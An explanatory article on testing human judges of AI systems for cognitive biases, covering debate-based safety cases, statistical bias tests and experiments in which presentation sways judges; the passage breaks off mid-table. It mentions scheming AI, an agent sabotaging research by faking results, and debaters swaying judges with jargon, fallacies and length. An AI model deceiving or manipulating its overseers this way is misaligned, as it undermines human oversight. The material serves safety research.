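# Testing human judges for known cognitive biases, and the problem of biases nobody has identified

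## Why does a safety argument depend on human judgement?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) rely on human judgement to train their systems, test them and decide whether to release them. Many of these judgements can't be checked against a known right answer, so a cognitive bias, a consistent tendency to err in one direction, can enter the system or the evidence for its safety without producing a visible mistake. Psychologists have described many such biases and built tests for them, and some safety researchers suggest using these tests as "bias checks" on the people who make the judgements. A bias check can detect a bias in a group of judges only if researchers have already described that bias.

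Here, a human judge is anyone whose verdict on an AI output or argument helps to train, evaluate or approve a system. The term covers both paid raters who compare chatbot answers and senior researchers who sign off safety assessments.

### How human verdicts train AI systems

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human judges see two outputs from a system and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the original system until its outputs score well with that model. This rewards whatever the judges prefer, so if they prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the system learns to give confident wrong answers. Irving and Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system which learns from human data might have no notion of truth separate from what people call the best answer.

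People make judgements at other points too. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe in *AI alignment is a human problem* how people select training data, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. Even where an AI system does the grading, people choose the principles it grades by. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

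Shi and colleagues compared human and AI judgement on 3,957 safety-relevant questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. All the questions had reliable reference answers, and 416 people gave 35,613 judgements. Committees of three people, working without AI help, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet, one of the AI models in the study, answered 65.3% correctly. The researchers had picked questions that models found hard, so neither figure describes everyday performance. On 12.7% of all the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5% the reverse was true, so leaving the judging entirely to either would lose some correct answers. The study could score people and models only because experts or curated answer keys had supplied the reference answers.

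Judging AI systems' work gets harder as the systems improve, because a person cannot easily tell whether a long program or a research plan is any good when the system that produced it knows more than they do. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give accurate feedback in that situation. One candidate is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and the developers reward the winning system.

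Irving and Askell illustrate the idea with the choice of where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The advocate of Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, the advocate of Bali answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the advocate of Alaska has no reply. The judge can follow this without knowing much about travel. If both systems are good at predicting which arguments would win, this one exchange also stands in for the many they did not have, because the loser would have made a better argument if there were one. The hope is that lying loses because an honest opponent can point out the flaw, but the judge still has to recognise the flaw when it is pointed out.

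### Questions without an answer key

In a non-verifiable domain, a correct answer may exist, but nobody can look it up, compute it or prove it at the time of the judgement. Much AI safety research is non-verifiable, whereas mathematics is largely verifiable because a reader or a program can check a proof line by line.

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular flaw so that they can study it, and they call it a model organism. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on such a model is to whether the next AI system is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose a detection method catches the deliberately flawed model every time. There is a fact about whether it would also catch a more capable system that had acquired the flaw by itself, but the direct way to find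 out is to put that system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to judge from indirect measurements instead, and reasonable experts disagree about what those measurements mean.

Judges can be right without an answer key. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, although nobody can write down exact criteria for one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. They think safety research contains many such tasks, and they cite precedents from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. The idea was abandoned only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. The delay was tolerable in physics, but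 a team that wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe may release it before any later experiment reveals the mistake.

### Random and systematic error

Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong box or misreading a sentence, tend to cancel out over many raters. Systematic errors lean the same way across judges or repetitions, so averaging does not remove them. A typical source is a bias that most people share.

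A majority vote shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is the sum of C(101, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 51 to 101. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now let a shared bias lower each judge to 45%. The majority is right only about 16% of the time. Enlarging the panel improves matters in one case and makes them worse in the other:

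| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

This is Condorcet's jury theorem. As Irving and Askell noted, majority votes turn weakly good judgements into strong ones and weakly bad judgements into worse ones. The vote count alone doesn't reveal the problem, because both panels produce moderate majorities. The unbiased panel splits on average about 61 to 40 for the right answer, and the biased panel about 56 to 45 for the wrong one.

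A bias may also affect only some questions. If judges are right 65% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 45% of the time on the remaining quarter, where they share a bias, their average is still 60%. A supervisor who knew only the average would expect the panel of 101 to be right 98% of the time, but it would be right only about 79% of the time, and nearly all its failures would be in the biased quarter. Errors do cluster in practice. In the data of Shi and colleagues, the committees that were right on 62.5% of all questions were right on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. Part of that gap will be due to difficulty, and the figures do not separate difficulty from bias.

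### The claim about human input in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Its writers break a top-level claim into smaller and smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. They also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or documents like them, for future systems.

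*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gave the question of bias checks its present form. It was written by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The sketch outlines a safety argument that a developer could make, with hypothetical details and acknowledged gaps. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent by debate, keeps training it while it is in use and confines it to an offline data centre. The agent's tasks exclude questions of value. A typical task is to work out the right rule for caching context in a piece of software, which would take a person perhaps 5 to 15 days.

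Buhl and colleagues do not try to show that the agent is always right. They try to show that its error rate stays below a limit, ε, and that errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Human judgement comes in through the following chain:

1. An agent that plays the debate game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
2. To defend this, the authors compare the actual debate with an idealised one that is too expensive to run. It lays out every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge rules at the end of every branch. The actual debate has to reach nearly the same results as the idealised one, and those results have to be mostly true.
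3. The results are mostly true only if the rulings that go in are accurate.
4. Since a model stands in for the person, accuracy requires two things. The human verdicts must have bounded systematic error with respect to reality, and the simulation must have bounded systematic error with respect to the human verdicts.

The chain mentions only systematic error because random errors should average out over training. Judges may be biased, as long as the resulting error stays below some ceiling. If the error exceeded that ceiling, even a perfect simulation of the judges would not help, because it would reproduce their biases.

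Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the claim with empirical results, such as trial debates. In verifiable domains like mathematics, a developer could compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. In non-verifiable domains, the developer could "at least" check whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. "At least" is a large concession, because a comparison with the truth measures all of the error on the questions tested, whatever caused it, while a bias check measures one cause at a time, and only causes that somebody thought to list.

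The authors attach three defeaters to this evidence.

Nobody knows how low the judges' error needs to be. The sketch does include a calculation for the trained agent, which compares the number of errors it can be expected to make with the minimum number of bad actions that sabotage would take. For illustration, an agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs on 0.1% of them makes ten errors on average. Ten may be tolerable if effective sabotage takes a hundred well-placed errors, but plainly not if it takes five. Trial debates and bias checks measure the error of the judges, however, and the sketch contains no formula for converting that into the agent's error rate, so a company could measure its judges' biases precisely and still not know whether they were small enough.

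Results from domains where answers can be verified may not carry over to domains where they can't. Judges who score well on mathematics have shown that they can follow mathematical arguments, but it is an open question how far that helps them weigh a research plan. In its May 2025 research agenda, the Alignment Team at UK AISI also raises the possibility that oversight methods in general work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee. If so, experiments on such tasks would miss the failures that researchers most need to find.

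The remaining defeater concerns bias checks most directly. Even if the judges pass these checks, there might be biases "we are unaware of". This phrase can mean two different things.

A judge may have a well-documented bias without noticing it. In anchoring, for example, people's numerical estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, but they may sincerely believe that the number made no difference. Asking judges whether they are biased can therefore miss the bias. This is much less of a problem for a bias check, because an experimenter can show different numbers to different groups and compare their estimates.

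An undocumented bias is one that no researcher has yet described. The people who write the tests do not know about it, so running the existing tests more carefully will not help. This is the more natural reading of the sentence, since "we" refers to the people who assemble the safety case, and it is also the harder problem. In an intermediate case, the bias is in the psychological literature but the team building the safety case has not come across it. That is a known bias that the team failed to test for, and the remedy is to read more widely.

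Buhl and colleagues do not rebut any of the three defeaters. They expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the argument. They suggest that moral and emotional biases matter less in AI research than in other fields, but that cognitive biases and failures of reasoning will remain. They are tentatively optimistic about better procedures, such as giving judges the right tools or finding the right number and type of judges, and about debate rules that let a debater block claims on which people are likely to be wrong. They also say that nobody can currently build a strong safety argument from their sketch.

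### Where the concern comes from

Irving and Askell raised most of these worries in 2019, when debate and its alternatives were still mainly proposals. They argued that direct questions to people may get wrong answers because people can be biased, lack expertise or have limited capacity to reason through long problems, and because some correct answers depend on the customs of a particular community. They maintained that a right answer can still exist in such cases, roughly the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and a warning about their own biases.

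Their central idea was that debate works as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody exposes the bias could still reach fair verdicts, because an honest debater has a strong incentive to expose it. A judge who readily accepts statements that fit the bias, and resists arguments against them, would teach the debaters to make more such statements. The authors' intuition was therefore that debate improves on the judge above some threshold of ability and makes things worse below it. They added that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They thought experiments were needed to find out which side of it people are on.

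Researchers proposed that people play all the parts in a debate, because no AI system at the time could hold the kind of debate they had in mind. In an informal trial among experts in theoretical computer science, two debaters argued over whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal, and one of them was lying. The judge, a layperson, picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not see what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding. A single anecdote proves little about debate, but this judge went wrong for a reason that would not appear on any list of named biases.

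Irving and Askell wanted to use debate where no other source of truth exists, since otherwise developers could train on that source directly. But without a source of truth, nobody can tell whether debate worked. They therefore proposed starting in verifiable domains, where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, and asked whether skill at judging would carry over to new domains. They listed tests of known biases as an optional criterion for a good experimental task. Their main fear was that a method would pass the experiments but not work.

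Irving later moved to UK AISI and co-wrote the 2025 safety case sketch, and UK AISI has since turned the concern into a research programme. It lists systematic human error among the open problems the sketch raised, and asks, among other things, for debate protocols that block such errors even when nobody knows where they are. UK AISI's agenda page *Cognitive Science* has a section headed "Systematic human error" and credits Irving and Askell for the initial thinking behind its questions. The page is part of the Alignment Project, a grant programme with total funding of £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

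The agenda page describes a problem that closely fits non-verifiable domains. The AI system knows more about the task than the raters do, and the quality of each output is knowable in theory even if nobody can discern it immediately. The raters may have idiosyncratic assumptions, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning or moral blind spots. UK AISI asks how to design the process so that the system still produces good outputs, and suggests studying whether it helps to pool many raters' answers, give confident raters more weight, let raters talk to each other first, or allow them more time.

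Some of these suggestions address shared bias more than others. Pooling judgements reduces random error, but if a bias makes the average judge right less than half the time, pooling makes the result less accurate, as the example of the 101 judges shows. Giving confident raters more weight helps if biased raters are less confident, but does harm if the bias makes people feel certain. Discussion can spread either a correction or an error through a group.

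Researchers also have less evidence about real judges than one might expect. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a research workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, states that anchoring and other familiar biases contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems. But it concedes that researchers have rarely applied the literature on these biases to judgements of open-ended text, which is what most AI systems produce. The biases plausibly carry over to these judgements, but this needs testing.

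In the Institute's most recent work, Bowkis and colleagues, including three of the four people who wrote the 2025 sketch, are more doubtful about the existing remedies. They accept that developers can select and train judges and give them better tools, but think this is unlikely to be enough. Debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those are still matters of judgement. They also describe a problem with combining individual verdicts. Ten research papers might each give some evidence that a new system is not scheming. If their uncertainties are independent, the combined case is strong. But if all ten rest on the same unexamined assumption, or if the reviewers who passed them share a bias, the papers can all be wrong together, and the tenth approval adds much less evidence than it appears to.

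## How can a bias be detected when there is no answer key?

Without an answer key, researchers can look for verdicts that change when nothing relevant to the case has changed, and for verdicts that contradict each other. In both cases some of the verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

### Changing something that should not matter

An invariance test checks whether verdicts change when they have no good reason to. Suppose a company wants to know whether its judges favour whichever argument they read first. It prepares two versions of a written debate about whether a monitoring method is reliable, which differ only in whether the case for the method comes first or second. The company randomly assigns each judge to one version and asks for a verdict. If 58% of judges accept the method when the case for it comes first and only 50% when it comes second, and the difference is too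 large to put down to chance, then the order probably affected the verdicts.

Random assignment makes this conclusion possible. Strict judges, tired judges and judges who distrust monitoring methods are equally likely to end up in either group, so they can't explain a large difference between the groups. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-written text, uses this reasoning to attribute differences between its groups to how it framed the task. Its 117 participants also saw the answers of four AI models in random order and under neutral names such as "Model A", which kept position and brand from distorting the ratings.

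An association in ordinary data is weaker evidence of bias. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people rated AI responses 5.56 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the position of the response. But nobody had assigned the lengths at random, so the longer responses may have contained more useful material. To test whether people prefer length itself, an experimenter would have to lengthen the same answer without improving it.

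The same procedure works for other features. To test whether wording matters, the experimenter describes one fact in two ways. *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* gives the example of a patient who reacts differently to a 90% success rate than to a 10% failure rate for the same operation. To test whether the stated author matters, the experimenter puts different names on the same text. To test for anchoring, the experimenter might ask one group whether a system's failure rate is above or below 2% and another whether it is above or below 40%, then ask both groups to estimate the rate. If the two numbers were drawn at random, they should not affect the estimates.

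It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. Padding an answer may make it clearer or more tedious, and rewriting it in a different tone may alter a claim. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which tests AI models as judges, uses seven manipulations. Four leave the answer itself unchanged and only add something to it. The other three use an AI model to rewrite the answer, so the researchers first had people confirm that the rewriting did not measurably change the quality of the answers. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), also about AI judges, changes only spelling and punctuation, under rules designed to preserve meaning, but the researchers did not check each edited text.

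Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran an invariance test on judgments of literary style, which have no answer key. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had the AI model GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people read pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched a named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Each participant saw no author labels, correct labels or reversed labels, assigned at random. Participants chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed labels, which credited it to Queneau. The texts were the same in all three groups, so the 13.7-point gap between correct and reversed labels must come from the labels.

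Why the labels influenced people is less certain. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some participants may have been deferring to a famous writer more than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found a similar effect, but only with AI models as the judges.

If a question has a single right answer, an invariance test also gives a minimum error rate. In the monitoring example, the judges' error rates on the two versions must differ by eight percentage points, whichever answer is right, so the judges are wrong at least 8% of the time on one version. The test does not show which version produces more errors, or how many errors the two have in common.

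### Verdicts that cannot all be right

A coherence test asks a judge several related questions and checks whether the answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this to AI forecasts of distant events. For example, the probabilities that women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 and that they will hold half or fewer must sum to one. A forecaster must also give the same answer to two phrasings of the same question. Researchers can detect a violation of either rule before the outcome is known.

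Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules. Let F(P) be the probability that a forecaster gives to claim P. Then:

- F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- If P implies Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q).
- F(P) × F(Q, given P) = F(P and Q).

Nobody's numbers fit such rules perfectly, so a tester needs a measure of how badly they fail. Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if that party wins. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. The researchers' own measure assumes a market in which prices adjust as people trade. If *a* is the probability of a claim and *b* the probability of its negation, the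 guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

This is zero when *a* and *b* sum to one. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, although the sum is also off by 0.1. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty because a bettor can exploit them more profitably.

Judges can pass one coherence test and fail another that seems almost the same. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a made-up case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics. Their average probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" summed to 0.98 in one group and 0.95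 in the other, close to the correct total of 1. But their probabilities for the four separate tribes summed to 1.54 and 1.77, an error that a test asking only about "friendly" and "hostile" would have missed. The group with the 1.77 total had just learned a standard technique for avoiding cognitive biases.

Judges may give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to one without feeling correspondingly balanced certainty about the two. In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, Windschitl points out that people's numerical probabilities for two exclusive outcomes commonly sum to one. But when participants expressed their certainty in words, more certainty about one outcome did not bring a matching loss of certainty about the other. People may know that the two numbers should sum to one and choose them accordingly,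 regardless of how certain they feel.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

Psychologists distinguish coherence, meaning that a person's judgements fit together, from correspondence, meaning that they fit the facts. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) illustrates the difference with beliefs about AIDS. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, but much closer to the truth. The paper cites an estimate that about 330,000 people in South Africa died because the government, whose beliefs were like the coherent person's, delayed treatment.

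Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if the two usually went together, but the evidence that they do is mixed. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (2016), Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer interviewed 133 men at a large economics conference, 123 of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The men estimated how often men with a positive result have cancer and how often men with cancer get a positive result. Bayes' rule fixes the ratio between these two numbers once the overall rates of cancer and of positive results are known, so the researchers could check whether each man's estimates were coherent. To measure accuracy, they compared other estimates, such as a man's lifetime risk of the disease, with published figures. The coherent respondents were no more accurate than the others, and if anything slightly less so.

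Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. They wrote a questionnaire on the rules of probability and gave it to participants in three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy. People who scored higher made more accurate forecasts, and their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure in the study. Paleka and colleagues likewise found that more consistent AI forecasters were generally more accurate.

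These results are compatible, since skill with probabilities probably helps a person across many forecasts, while coherence on a single topic is weak evidence that the person has the facts right. Making forecasts coherent also doesn't always make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted an AI forecaster's answers to make them consistent, the answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and the forecasts did not become more accurate. Mandel and colleagues made a similar correction to the analysts' probabilities and reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, because the probabilities were too high overall and forcing them to sum to one removed the excess. All these studies could measure accuracy because the researchers had outcomes, published figures or calculated answers. In a non-verifiable domain, a tester who treats coherence as a sign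 of accuracy has to assume that the two are connected there too.

Agreement between judges has the same weakness. If each of two judges independently has a probability *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². They therefore agree 82% of the time whether both are right 90% of the time or a shared bias makes both wrong 90% of the time. High agreement shows that judges respond to the same things, which may include the same irrelevant feature. The AI judges that Haverals and Martin tested were fairly consistent when they repeated a comparison, averaging 0.78 on a consistency measure. But the labels shifted the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, far more than they shifted people's choices.

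### Poor discrimination or a lean towards one answer

Judges who often make mistakes may be unable to tell good work from bad, or may see the difference but approve too readily. These problems need different remedies, and signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, can separate them. The tester has to know the right answers to use it, which means planting flaws in some of the material or using questions whose answers are withheld from the judges.

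Suppose three panels each review 100 sound research plans and 100 plans with a planted flaw. The counts are invented:

| Panel | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Verdicts that are right | Discrimination (*d*′) | Lean (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| B | 98 | 58 | 70% | 1.85 | −1.13 |
| C | 42 | 2 | 70% | 1.85 | +1.13 |

All three panels are right 70% of the time. To separate discrimination from lean, the theory supposes that each plan gives a judge an impression of soundness, that the judge approves if the impression exceeds a personal threshold, and that the impressions of sound and of flawed plans follow two bell curves of equal width. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. If H is the share of sound plans that a panel approves and F the share of flawed ones, then

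*d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F) and *c* = −½(*z*(H) + *z*(F)).

The distance between the two curves is *d*′, and a *d*′ of zero means the panel cannot tell sound plans from flawed ones. The position of the threshold is *c*, which is negative for a panel that leans towards approval. For panel B, *z*(0.98) is 2.05 and *z*(0.58) is 0.20, so *d*′ is 1.85 and *c* is −1.13.

Panel B distinguishes sound plans from flawed ones much better than panel A does, but it approves 58 flawed plans where A approves 30. If B's judges were strict enough to put their threshold at the midpoint, they would be right about 82% of the time. Panel A's threshold is already at the midpoint, so being stricter or more lenient wouldn't help. It needs better tools, more knowledge or different people. Panel C distinguishes the plans as well as B but rejects most of the sound ones, which is wasteful but less dangerous than B's leniency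 if approval means releasing a system.

An irrelevant feature can make judges worse at telling good reasoning from bad, rather than pushing all their verdicts in one direction. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Each participant saw either no label or one of four labels describing how a person, an AI or both had written the comments. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. The human label therefore shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about half a point. A tester who had used only sound comments would have missed this effect. Participants' confidence would not have revealed it either,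 because it was about the same under all the labels.

### How many judges a test needs

In any invariance test, the two groups will differ somewhat by chance. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size that does exist, and 80% is a common target. With these standards, the number of judges needed for each version is approximately

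*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of judges who accept the claim in each version, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift from 50% to 58%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4936 / 0.0064, or about 600 judges per version and 1,200 in total.

An eight-point shift matters because majority votes magnify it. If a bias lowers each judge's accuracy from 54% to 46%, the accuracy of a 101-judge panel falls from about 79% to about 21%.

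With 100 judges per version, a test has about a one-in-five chance of detecting that shift. Even if exactly half of each group accepted the claim, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −14 to +14 points. After such a study, a company with a biased panel could often truthfully report that it "found no significant bias."

Paid raters are easy to recruit in the hundreds, but senior researchers who can assess a safety argument are not. A small group can provide more data if each judge assesses many items, some in one version and some in the other. Differences in how strict the judges are then largely cancel out. But judges who see both versions may guess the purpose of the test. For this reason, Haverals and Martin showed no participant more than one type of label and did not mention AI to the group without labels.

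### Testing many biases at once

Checking for a long list of biases also raises the risk of false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on judges who have none of the biases, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must be significant at the 0.25% level. The company then needs about 1,150 judges per version to detect the eight-point shift, or about 46,000 across the 20 tests if every test uses new people.

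Tests can also miss biases that are present. If judges have 20 biases and a team tests for each with 80% power, it will miss four on average and has about a 1% chance of finding them all. Pooling several biases into one test makes it easier to detect that at least one is present, but harder to tell which. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect for four manipulations together but could not establish one for any of them separately.

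Companies can use fewer judges by varying several features in the same test. If they randomize the order, length and stated author independently for each judge, every verdict counts towards all three comparisons. This works well as long as the features do not interact. If a famous name matters only on a long answer, for example, they need enough judges in each combination to detect that.

### Putting an upper limit on an effect

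A safety argument needs evidence that a bias is small. An ordinary significance test is poor evidence of this, because a study with too few judges can also find nothing. Lakens (2017) observes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then assumes the true effect is at least that large and checks whether the data rule this out. Medical researchers use the method to check that a cheaper drug is not worse than an expensive one, as *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* explains.

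Suppose a company decides that shifts below eight points are tolerable. The standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift of +8 points or more and the other to rule out a shift of −8 points or less. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −8 and +8. With 1,000 judges per version and an observed difference of one point, the interval runs from about −2.7 to +4.7, so the company can rule out a shift of eight points. With 100 judges per version, the same difference gives an interval from about −10.6 to +12.6, which is too wide to rule out a shift that large.

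Stricter limits quickly become expensive. The table gives the approximate number of judges per version for an 80% chance of success when acceptance is around 50%:

| Size of shift | Judges per version to detect it if it exists | Judges per version to rule it out if there is no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 600 | 670 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 10,700 |

Statistical analysis cannot determine what the limit should be. Buhl and colleagues left open how low the judges' error has to be for a debate-trained system to be safe, so a company that chose eight points, or two, would have to justify that choice on other grounds. A limit also applies only to the bias and the kind of question for which it was established.

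### Who decides what should not matter?

Every invariance test depends on a decision that some feature ought to make no difference. People can reasonably dispute many of these decisions.

A judge who prefers longer answers, for example, may be right to do so, because a longer answer may contain more evidence. When Liu and colleagues lengthened one side of a debate about a detective story, they also gave that side an additional supporting reason, which may have legitimately persuaded some judges. A tester can avoid this problem by padding the answer with repetition, but that tests for a fault that AI systems may seldom display, since a fluent system can usually add new material.

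People also disagree about whether a text's author should affect how we judge it. Haverals and Martin describe some literary critics who hold that an author's identity should play no part in interpretation, and others who hold that readers always draw on what they know about who wrote a text and why. For factual claims, a source's track record is often good evidence, especially if the reader can't check the claim. Nahar and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the task of deciding whether a comment commits a fallacy, which depends on the comment's argument and not on who wrote it.

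Logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. A surgeon who mentions a 90% success rate rather than a 10% failure rate may be signalling that the operation is advisable, and a patient who responds to that is not obviously irrational. Arkes and colleagues leave this issue aside and refer readers to other researchers' critiques of the assumption that such wordings convey the same information. Anchors raise a similar question, because a number in a colleague's draft may be an informed guess, while a randomly drawn number gives a judge no information.

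Rules of coherence can fail in the same way. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. These choices break a formal rule of consistency, that adding an option should not reverse a preference between the existing ones. But the guest is following a sensible principle of politeness that the rule leaves out. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without considering the person's aims and values.

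Arkes and colleagues go further and doubt that incoherence does much harm. Of the 1,036 articles they found on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, only four tested whether people lost anything by doing this. In those four experiments, trading against the participants sharply reduced the reversals or their cost, often within a few rounds. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Their argument is also weaker for judges of AI systems. The participants learned because they could see themselves losing money, whereas a judge in a non-verifiable domain may never find out that a verdict was wrong.

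Testers can reduce disputes by writing down before the experiment which features should not matter and why, and by asking people who disagree with them to comment. They can also test only changes that hardly anyone would consider relevant, such as swapping the order of two unaltered answers. A positive result is then hard to explain away, but this restriction excludes many of the features that AI systems can vary most easily, including length, tone and choice of words.

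## Which known biases appear when people judge AI answers and debates?

The way an AI system presents an argument can sway the people judging it. People also tend to become more confident in an AI system's answer after trying to check it, even when the answer is wrong. Both findings rest on only a few experiments because, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias*, researchers have rarely looked for such biases in AI oversight.

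### Debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues asked people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They used four short stories with published solutions, none about a serious crime. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read only the debate, not the story. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One debater argues that the thief is a guest whose pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. The other accuses a retired colonel who came in a baggy suit with large pockets.

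Each debater spoke three times: to describe the case, to make the accusation and to rebut the opponent. The researchers first generated a plain version of each debate. They then had an AI model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways, and left the other side's words unchanged:

- Anchoring: the debater picked one fact from the opening and kept returning to it as the point against which to weigh everything else. This is a looser sense of the word than the usual one, which concerns numbers.
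- Fallacies: the debater used faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible.
- Jargon: the debater described ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
- Length: the debater added a second reason, with its own supporting facts.

The study used 64 manipulated debates (four stories, four manipulations, two sides and two versions of each) and 4 plain ones. The researchers manipulated the true side as often as the false side to separate the effect of presentation from the effect of truth. They recruited 400 people online, offered them a bonus for naming the culprit, and excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate.

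When the first speaker's side was the manipulated one, 66.9% of participants chose the first speaker. When it was the second speaker's side, only 49.7% did. Half of that gap is 8.6 points, which is the average shift towards the manipulated side. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The separate estimates are much less certain:

| Manipulation | Participants | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
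|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
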